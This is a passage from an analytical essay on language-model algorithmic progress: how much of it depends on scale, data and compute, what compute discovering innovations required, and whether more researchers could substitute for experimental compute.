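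They then tested whether the gains grew with scale. They trained transformers (1.6 million to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (1.6 million to 20.5 million) on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimate of the error that even a perfect model would make and fitted a power law to the remaining error.

| Design | Exponent | Fall in remaining error from ten times more compute |
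|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The change from LSTM to transformer made the curve noticeably steeper, but the later refinements hardly affected the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other strongly scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's. They calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula instead of measuring it. By their equation, the switch saved little compute until training runs became very large. The gain is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP.

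At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, they estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 |
| All three multiplied | About 3,360 |

The new rule and the change from LSTMs to transformers together account for 88% of the total, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, which commentators still sometimes quote.

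The current total of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents, or many small methods they did not test. They cite other research that estimates a 3-fold gain from datasets and a 1.6-fold gain from tokenizers, which together would account for a factor of 4.8. But the 6.5 is uncertain because the two totals may not cover the same period. Gundlach and colleagues get their annual rate of 2.1-fold by spreading the 3,360-fold gain over eleven years, while the 22,000-fold estimate starts in 2014. If both covered eleven years, the gap would be about 28-fold.

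Small training runs gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold over ten years, compared with 32-fold from hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law.

### How a gain grows with compute

Suppose the old method's error at compute C is aC^(−α), and the new method's error is bC^(−β). To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs some smaller amount C′, where

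bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If β is larger, the gain rises with compute. With the exponents for the LSTM and the retro transformer, the power is about 0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

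In this formula, C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, the power becomes β/α − 1, which is larger. In a review published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho reports gains this way, using the earlier version of the Gundlach paper. A transformer using 10¹⁵ FLOP was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM, and one using 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP was 26 times more efficient. Compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the power is log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.42.

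Going from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP multiplies the compute by another 3.3 million. If the power stays the same, the gain becomes 26 × (3.3 million)^0.42, or about 14,000. A slightly lower power gives a very different result:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain if the power is 0.42 | Gain if the power is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | 26 |
| 10¹⁸ | About 110 | About 90 |
| 10²⁰ | About 780 | About 440 |
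| 10²³ | About 14,000 | About 5,000 |

The size of the gain also depends on whether the calculation fixes the old method's compute or the new one's. If a transformer uses 10²³ FLOP, a 14,000-fold gain means that an LSTM would need 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match it. Gundlach and colleagues instead fix the old method's compute, which gives smaller numbers. Their rounded fits for the LSTM and the retro transformer imply a gain of about 230-fold if the LSTM uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but about 1,400-fold if the transformer uses that amount. This sixfold difference is about as large as the gap they were trying to explain. Ho's estimate is of how much extra compute would have matched the progress in methods. That is closer to fixing the new model's compute, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different quantities.

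### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The experiments used far less compute than the models they are meant to explain. According to the review for Epoch AI, the earlier version estimated gains at up to 10²³ FLOP from runs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Ho points out that the gains could depend more or less strongly on scale as scale increases.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by changing that difference by 25% in either direction. With the LSTM's error held at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla's rule accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the evidence that they contributed most of it is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

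The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. They give the example of plain gradient descent, which people long thought was much worse than Adam, the basis of AdamW, for training transformers, until a study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Their LSTM also sent its error signal back through at most 32 tokens at a time, although the training passages had 128. On the other hand, 128-token passages are too short to show much of the transformer's advantage on long text.

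Other research offers mixed evidence that the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids in translation.

Even with perfect data, the rate of algorithmic progress would depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, treating mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. The series improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The rate can also depend on the chosen level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates a halving time of 7.7 months for networks with 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for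 networks with 88%.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of Ho's method. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and never improved it, but its advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025 because they trained larger models, Ho's method would record progress of almost 40% a year with no new ideas. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he is not an expert, and he relies heavily on Gundlach's results, so his essay is not independent evidence for them. He also suspects that Gundlach's reconstruction fits too well, since it leaves out the methods that made it practical to train models on long passages.

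Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better algorithms were making training about four times more efficient each year, or about 16,000 times over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this gain comes from counting hardware twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut its usable share of their peak speed from 60% to 40%. If engineers then get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But the full increase in chips already includes that computing, so multiplying the two counts it twice.

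Newer evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence by treating mixture of experts as scale-invariant. Forethought cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain rises with compute, although their estimates of its size differ. Replacing Gundlach's factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000-fold. However, this change may not explain much of Ho's trend, because Ho's team treated mixture of experts mainly as a possible complication for later models.

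Scale dependence may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times more capable, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises.

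They then offer another explanation for Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute and so had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The transformer's history gives this explanation some support, since its designers wanted a network that made good use of parallel chips. If the explanation is right, past gains are a poor guide to what people could discover with a fixed amount of compute. But it does not change how much of the past gain needed larger runs.

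### Could better data explain the rest?

Ho's original method cannot separate better algorithms from better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the supposed progress in algorithms came from data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, an open model that performs far better than Llama 2 although its design and training setup are nearly the same. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that developers test. Companies also pay experts to write problems and answers, and two suppliers of this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

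Ho's review for Epoch AI largely accepts this argument. Ho's best guess is that efficiency now improves tenfold a year, counting better data and later stages of training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in their designs seem far too small to explain this. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may explain part of it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they make distilled models look more efficient than they are.

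Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a version of this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, with seven text collections from the same years. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages linked from Reddit, while the newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained filter selected as useful from a much larger part of the web. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

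At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data brought a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han call the two improvements mostly independent because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But using the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. As in Gundlach's experiments, gains measured separately overstate the combined gain.

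This is good evidence that data mattered, but it does not contradict the claim that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the experiment leaves out the change from LSTMs. The experiment also uses test scores, which improve when developers choose text that resembles the tests. Ho's 2024 study and Gundlach's experiments instead measured how well models predict ordinary text. Better data therefore explains more of the recent rise in test scores than of the original 22,000-fold estimate.

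Gains from better data may also depend on scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can store so little, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which concludes that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. The design changes may instead help more at larger scale. Patel and Han note that much research on model design aims to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit their small experiments would hardly show.

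### Progress since everyone adopted the transformer

A study of recent models can show algorithmic progress without the change from LSTMs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used training compute, release period and developer to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

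They attribute about 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Methods that spread through the whole industry brought only a 7.5-fold gain. However, their equation counts any advantage that grows with model size as an effect of compute, so their result does not imply that an LSTM trained with GPT-4.5's compute would perform nearly as well.

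The 7.5-fold gain is also evidence that scale doesn't explain everything. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is about 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than Ho's original estimate. Nearly all of these models were presumably transformers, so the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs can't be the cause. Better data, distillation and training aimed at the tests seem more likely.

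Below the frontier, efficiency improved faster. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that, after accounting for compute and release period, a developer's models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than its models at the 10th. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute, and estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. These estimates measure how quickly others can match a leading model using less compute, which distillation makes easier, rather than how quickly the leading models improve.

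Records of past models probably can't show how much of this recent progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into a single measure of capability, could not check for this dependence because its starting models covered too narrow a range of training compute. Experiments like Gundlach's could measure it, but they would need much larger training runs.

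### What this means for the three patterns

If a method's gain grows with compute, the method becomes more valuable as hardware improves, even before anyone discovers it. Suppose the gain grows with the 0.25 power of compute and would have been tenfold when hardware could first run the method. With 10,000 times more compute, the gain would be 100-fold. The method may also become easier to find, because even a poor version would clearly beat the old method. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer. A badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice.

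The same formula shows how an algorithm can sit unused. If a new method has a steeper curve but starts with a higher error, it will perform worse than the old method until compute passes the point where the curves cross. Suppose they cross at 10²⁰ FLOP and the power is again 0.25. The new method will need ten times as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, match it at 10²⁰, and have a tenfold advantage at 10²⁴. Its shelf time ends at the crossing point, but most of its value comes later.

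Researchers do not seem to have had to wait for more compute before the transformer could outperform the LSTM. Gundlach's fits for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a processor doing a billion operations a second could perform in less than three hours. The estimate is rough because the curves are nearly parallel, but it supports the view that the transformer was invented later than hardware would have allowed.

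Scale-dependent gains also make it harder to measure how much compute helps researchers discover new methods. A larger computer can help them find new methods, but it can also make existing methods more valuable. Both effects raise measured algorithmic progress, but only the first requires a discovery. If measured progress slowed after compute stopped growing, the reason could be that existing methods had stopped becoming more valuable, even if researchers were still finding new ones as quickly as before.

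Forethought used figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how much of the measured progress depended on growth in compute. With the actual growth, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, almost entirely from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Measured efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

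Methods that work better at larger scale also give a simple reason why algorithms and hardware might improve at similar rates, a coincidence that puzzled Hanson. If computing gets steadily cheaper and developers use the savings to train larger models, the gain from such a method grows steadily too. This fits well with Hanson's suggestion that some known algorithms become worthwhile only on large problems. He also suggested that better hardware helps people discover new algorithms. That may also be right, but rising efficiency is weak evidence for it, because running one good method on more and more computing power can produce the same rise.

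## How much compute did it take to find the algorithms now in use?

A method that saves a lot of computing may have taken a lot of computing to discover, in which case the discovery may have had to wait for better hardware. If the search took little computing, people could probably have found the method earlier.

### Three ways compute helps people discover methods

More compute allows more trials, which matters because most ideas fail. If one idea in a hundred works, a researcher needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of finding one that does. Karpathy pays about $2 for a small test of nanochat, so 300 such tests would cost about $600. The transformer's designers tested many variants too.

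Other methods need larger trials. PTD-P, a 2021 method, splits the training of one model across many chips, and its developers tested it on hardware about as fast as 480 Nvidia H100s. Tests on a single chip could not have shown whether hundreds of chips would spend too long waiting for one another.

Larger runs can also reveal gains that grow with scale. Gundlach estimates that replacing Kaplan's scaling rule with Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by a factor of 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A factor of 1.2 is easy to miss because two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

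Researchers can often choose between repeating a small trial and running a larger one. Suppose a new method is 5% more efficient than the old one, and chance typically shifts the measured efficiency of a run by 10%. A researcher would need about 32 runs of each method to be fairly sure of the difference. But if the ratio of the two methods' efficiencies grows with the 0.25 power of compute, the gain would be about 50% in runs about four times larger, and one run of each method would probably be enough. Those two runs would use about an eighth as much compute as the 64 small ones. If the gain does not depend on scale, it would still be only 5% in a larger run, so the researcher would have to rely on repetition.

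### What 36 innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop methods that companies adopted. From the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors, Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some change the network, and others clean up the text, save memory or spread the training over many chips.

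For each innovation, Barnett found the original paper and calculated the total FLOP used to train all the models in it, including those for ablations. Barnett also estimated the peak speed of the hardware. The table gives these speeds as equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

| Innovation | Year | Published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
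| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

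The transformer was one of the algorithms that took the least compute to find. Its larger translation model trained in three and a half days, and at the same speed all the published experiments would have taken about six days on one machine. At the price Brown and Fogelson estimate for the Titan supercomputer, those experiments would have cost about $4,800 in 2012. They therefore support the view that the idea for the transformer came later than the hardware needed to find it.

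Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of them do the same calculation more efficiently. Their developers could check them with a few training steps, because the finished model would be mathematically the same. But these methods often needed a lot of hardware, since many are ways to use hundreds of chips at once.

Among the other 27, the compute used in the published experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on these experiments roughly doubled each year. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware tended to use more compute. They may have run larger tests simply because they could, so the growth doesn't prove that methods became harder to find.

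Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap on total compute equal to the amount used to train GPT-2.

| Cap on total compute (FLOP) | Innovations that fit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 11 |
| 10²⁰ | 14 |
| 10²¹ | 18 |
| 10²² | 24 |
| 10²³ | 29 |

About half of the innovations would also fit under a hardware cap of eight H100s, but they are not all the same ones, because several methods that used negligible FLOP needed far more than eight chips. Only about a third would fit under both the 10²¹ FLOP cap and the eight-H100 cap.

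### What the published experiments leave out

Researchers usually publish the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals leave out most failed experiments. For example, if the transformer's designers kept their machine busy for three months, they used about 15 times as much compute as the published runs, but still less than 10²¹ FLOP.

The totals also leave out earlier research. The transformer's figure, for example, doesn't include the experiments behind attention, shortcut connections or layer normalization.

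Testing a method at full size can take more compute than discovering it. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind Chinchilla's scaling law used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Chinchilla itself took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so Barnett's estimate must exclude the run that confirmed the scaling law. DeepSeek also used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check a training method that OpenAI had already published, more than Barnett counts for the method's original experiments.

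Some of the published figures probably overstate the compute a discovery needed. For example, the total for one method of splitting a model among chips is 7 × 10²² FLOP because its developers trained large models with it. The method gives mathematically the same results as ordinary training, so tests using far less compute could have shown that it worked. Barnett therefore treats the totals as lower bounds on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

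The finding about caps holds even with fairly large errors in the compute figures, because the innovations required such different amounts of compute. If every search took ten times the published compute, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would allow 14 innovations instead of 18. If every search took 100 times as much, the cap would allow 11. Both counts assume that the nine cases with negligible compute would still be negligible.

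Barnett's list is still a narrow sample. It covers only open models, so it misses anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. It also leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. And developers tend to cite their own work, as DeepSeek did for 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3.

### Do the most valuable methods need the most compute?

A cap that allowed half of these innovations might still block most of the progress if the other half were much more valuable. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the best methods are the ones that need the most compute. Their terms "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" roughly correspond to scale-invariant and scale-dependent. They say that a compute-dependent method may do little for small models, or even harm them.

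The team took estimates of each method's compute-equivalent gain from earlier papers, then tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. A score of 2 means a model using the new method needed half as many steps as the ordinary model to reach the same error.

| Method | Type | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Score at 50 million parameters | Score at 110 million |
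|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
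| Last three combined | Independent | No estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the earlier ones, which reduces computation on long passages. Multi-query attention shares keys and values across attention heads, which saves memory when the finished model runs. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of calculations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

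In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, one of the team, concludes from this work that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to compute-dependent methods.

But the team's own evidence suggests that discovering the transformer's advantage took little compute. The team bases its estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain on the original translation results, in which neither transformer used more than 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small amount even by the standards of 2017. Critics of the study say that the early experiments on mixture of experts and multi-query attention were about as small. Later versions of these methods may have needed more compute, as DeepSeekMoE did, but it is unclear how much those refinements added.

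The experiments also tested very few compute-dependent methods. Critics pointed out that an early version tested only one, multi-query attention. The team later added sparse attention, but neither test measured its method's main benefit. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model faster, not to lower its error during training. The original 2019 tests, mostly on small models, had already shown this speedup. In the part of the model that generates the output, the time per token fell from 46 millionths of a second to 3.8 millionths.

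The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half in the larger model, so these methods may depend on scale too. At that size, sparse attention finished with a lower error than the ordinary model, so its score should have been above 1, not 0.96. Correcting the score might strengthen the team's case, but tests on two small models can't establish how a method behaves in a large one.

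The critics' best point is that even when a method's gain grows with scale, a researcher could easily predict it by testing the method at several small sizes and fitting a curve. They note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from runs with a thousandth of its compute or less, though they accept that gains from methods companies keep secret may be harder to predict. Sanderson and colleagues show at most that gains change with scale, not that researchers need large runs to find them.

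### How much of laboratories' compute goes to experiments?

Companies' spending gives a better idea of what a whole search costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced.

To reach the $5 billion total, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", so Epoch AI doubled it. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the share for final runs would fall from about 10% to about 7%. If it hadn't spread the cost at all, the share would be about 12%, so the assumption makes little difference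 to the conclusion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these figures to make the same comparison in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
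| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. A dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix mistakes or plan the next test.

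Even so, these sums are far larger than the cost of the experiments in published papers. The experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which would cost about $1.6 million at the price Brown and Fogelson assume for rented H100s. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute other than final runs. Much of that money paid for other work, so the difference isn't all due to failed trials. But published papers are clearly a poor guide to how much a leading company spends on searching for algorithms.

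A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

Newer figures show total spending rising, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. OpenAI's research and development budget, including staff, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI more than quadrupled its computing capacity during 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for research and training. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure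 from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but that includes the cost of serving customers.

The size of a company's final training run can also be a misleading guide to how much compute it used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

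### Many small runs or a few large ones?

These budgets don't show how large the experiments were. The $4.5 billion could have paid for nine more sets of final runs, or for 90,000 experiments at $50,000 each.

Tom Davidson argues that researchers can use smaller experiments to predict what will happen in large models. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer companies can now afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments have become very large by anyone else's standards. A test on hundreds of H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, but few university researchers could afford it. He thinks such medium-sized experiments are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods.

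They disagree less than they first seem to, because neither thinks researchers must test every idea at full size. Barnett's figures also suggest a middle position. If recent trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025 used. It is still uncertain how far below full size an experiment can be before its results become unreliable.

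The amount of compute needed to find better algorithms affects how well different limits on compute would work. A limit on the size of each run would still allow much of the search. By Barnett's total, the more than 400 models behind Chinchilla's scaling law used less than 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each on average, although the largest used much more. Developers could still try thousands of ideas in small models, but they could not check which ones worked at full size. They would also lose the extra gains from methods that help more as compute grows.

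A limit on total compute would directly reduce the number of trials. With 10²³ FLOP, a laboratory could do one run of that size or 1,000 runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. But the limit's effect would depend on how often the allowance was renewed. Barnett gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month. A laboratory that used a year's allowance on one innovation would have 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, enough for the published experiments behind any one of 25 of the 36 innovations.

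Limiting hardware to eight H100s would mostly block methods for training on many chips. That would do little to slow a laboratory with only eight chips, which would have little use for most of those methods.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries. Josephson expects export controls to slow the discovery of major methods without stopping progress. Both might be right about different limits. DeepSeek built a leading model under export controls, but it had enough compute to spend more than 10²³ FLOP on each of several innovations. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory could discover with a hundredth as much compute.

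The critics who think small experiments are enough also expect less compute to slow progress. One guessed that cutting a company's compute fivefold would make its human researchers improve algorithms about half as fast. This assumes that progress rises with roughly the 0.43 power of compute, a figure based on judgment rather than an experiment.

Estimates based on past experiments may overstate the effect of a compute cap, because researchers had little reason to save compute. Barnett expects that with less of it, they would run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute to develop. But a fixed cap would become more restrictive if new methods kept needing larger experiments. At 2.53-fold growth a year, the compute needed to develop a new method would rise from 10²¹ FLOP to about 10²³ in five years.

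## Could more thinking replace the experiments?

If people discover algorithms by running experiments, progress should slow when experimental compute stops growing, however many researchers there are. But thinking can reduce the compute needed. A good researcher rules out bad ideas without testing them, designs smaller tests and stops hopeless runs early. AI systems now do part of this work, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might one day add the equivalent of millions of researchers. How much that would speed up its progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

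### The economists' model

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution function. Let L be research labor, K experimental compute and Y the pace of algorithmic progress, with all three set to 1 at today's level. If labor and compute have equal weight,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so extra researchers can fully make up for missing compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so each doubling of labor speeds up progress by about 40%, without limit. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

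If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows without limit, so Y approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.

| ρ | Speed-up from 10 times the labor | From 100 times | From 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

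The ceiling limits the speed of progress but not how far it can go. At 32 times today's pace, ten years of progress would take less than four months. But if ideas get harder to find, the pace will fall again once extra labor stops helping.

Tom Davidson uses this model in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labor and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would put the ceiling at roughly six times today's pace.

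### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing and staff substitute for each other in AI research. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have started using far more computing per employee.

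The usual measure of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu first treated the second input as raw compute and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies a ρ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and measured the supply of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

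The answers differ because computing got cheaper while experiments near the frontier got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A test at one-hundredth of the largest scale then costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If research depends on raw compute, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labor. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, they paid more for something that had become more expensive because they could not do without it.

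The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it stayed constant at some other value, because the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

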